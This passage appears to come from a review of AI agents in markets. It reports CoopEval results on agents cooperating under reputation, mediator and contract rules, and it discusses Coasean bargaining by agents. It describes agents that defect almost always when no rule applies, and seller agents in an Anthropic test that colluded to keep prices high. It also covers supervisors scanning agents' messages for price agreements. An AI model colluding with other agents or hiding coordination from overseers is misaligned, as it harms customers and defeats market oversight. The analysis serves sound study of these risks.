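Tewolde and colleagues had the agents propose mediators and contracts and vote on the proposals. They tested six models in every combination, telling each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

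| Rule | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
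| Contract | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Without any of these rules, all the newer models defected almost every time. Contracts and mediators worked best overall, though GPT-4o did badly with a mediator because it often failed to delegate. These figures measure payoffs, not rates of cooperation. Gemini could score above 1 under contracts because it collected payments from other players. Claude scored low under contracts partly because it was too generous to players that defected.

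In theory, all four kinds of rule can sustain full cooperation, but everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each of them. Whether agents cooperate depends on how well they understand the rule and what they expect of each other.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose to at least 0.99. Without any rule, it fell to 0.02 because the few cooperative agents scored worse and disappeared. The simulation changes the mix of models but not how each model behaves, so part of the improvement comes from lower-scoring models dropping out. That may not happen in a market where users can't tell that their agents are doing badly.

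All the agents had the same kind of objective, their own points, but different designs. The results show that agents with different designs can cooperate under suitable rules. They don't show how cooperation would change with the number of objectives, and most of the games had only two players.

### Bargaining over rights

The idea behind these contracts goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many harms by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining that cheap and easy. If everyone affected by a deal has an agent, the people left out of an ordinary sale can negotiate too.

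Suppose a truck saves $6 by using a street where its fumes would cost the residents $4 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck's agent pays them between $4 and $6 and the truck drives through. If the truck has the right to pass, it drives through without paying. If the fumes would instead cost the residents $9, the truck takes another route in both cases, because the residents refuse the agent's offer if they hold the right and pay for the detour if they don't. The truck's route therefore depends on the costs, and who holds the right at the start only affects who pays.

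Such deals rarely happen today because finding the residents, agreeing on a price and collecting the money would cost far more than $6. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic study of agents in digital markets, predicts that agents will greatly reduce these transaction costs. In a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) argues that AI is already reducing them.

Even when bargaining is easy, the parties may be dishonest. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each has a reason to hold out for more. Krier proposes that each homeowner's agent privately state the lowest price the homeowner would accept, and that software combine these prices into a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that exaggerating wouldn't increase anyone's payment and could prevent the deal.

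This isn't true for the homeowner with the highest price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, so each has to be paid $20,000. If the third owner claims to need $30,000 and the developer will spend up to $100,000, all three get $30,000. If the developer's limit is $80,000, the same claim blocks a project that everyone would have accepted. Krier also suggests charging owners a percentage of any price they state, which would make exaggeration more expensive.

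Faster negotiation alone can't solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result assumes that haggling takes no time or effort, so under its conditions a buyer and a seller will still miss some worthwhile deals even if their agents exchange a million offers a second.

If the truck has the right to pass, poor residents may also be unable to pay for a detour, even when the fumes harm them badly. Krier accepts that the initial rights affect who becomes richer and even which outcome the market reaches, and wants democratic politics to set those rights. For decisions about a neighbourhood's character, Krier would have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding. Krier also relies on the state to enforce contracts and forbid acts that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as releasing a pathogen.

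### Reputation, escrow and supervision

Most proposals for agent markets borrow protections from human markets. The most common is reputation, which would help with some of the failures in these tests. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest combining an agent's bid with a quality score based partly on the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. Overconfident agents would then win less work. Tomašev and colleagues propose digitally signed certificates of past performance, which a buyer can check even if it has never dealt with the seller.

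Reputation did worst of the four kinds of rules in *CoopEval*. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. But these agents couldn't refuse a partner, whereas a buyer in a marketplace can avoid a seller with a bad record. A marketplace also has to stop agents from escaping their records by registering again under a new name.

Escrow protects against broken promises by having a third party hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers, so neither side has to trust the other. It works much better for software repairs, which automatic tests can check, than for legal advice, because the buyer may not find out for years whether the advice was good. Escrow also can't help someone who made a bad deal, such as the owner of the $38 bicycle, since both sides did what they promised.

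Enforceable contracts performed best in *CoopEval*, but they can also strengthen a cartel. Anthropic's sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" meant keeping prices high. A contract that penalized any seller for cutting its price would have kept them to their agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support this kind of collusion. A marketplace therefore has to decide which contracts to enforce, and it can't rely on the parties' consent, because both sellers in a cartel agree to the terms.

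Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, consider agents that negotiate licences for authors and for the AI companies that want to use their work. They expect these agents to miscoordinate, conflict and collude, and propose to control them with legal rules, technical protocols and institutions that oversee the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues expect that other AI agents would do much of the monitoring, because people couldn't keep up with the trades.

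A supervisor could ban private channels between sellers and search their messages for price agreements. Price matching through a public board is harder to prevent, because customers need to see the prices and sellers can see whatever customers see. The supervisor would have to judge whether prices were too high, which requires estimating the sellers' costs well. It would know the cost in Anthropic's test, where every seller paid 10, but in most markets it would have to rely on information from the sellers.
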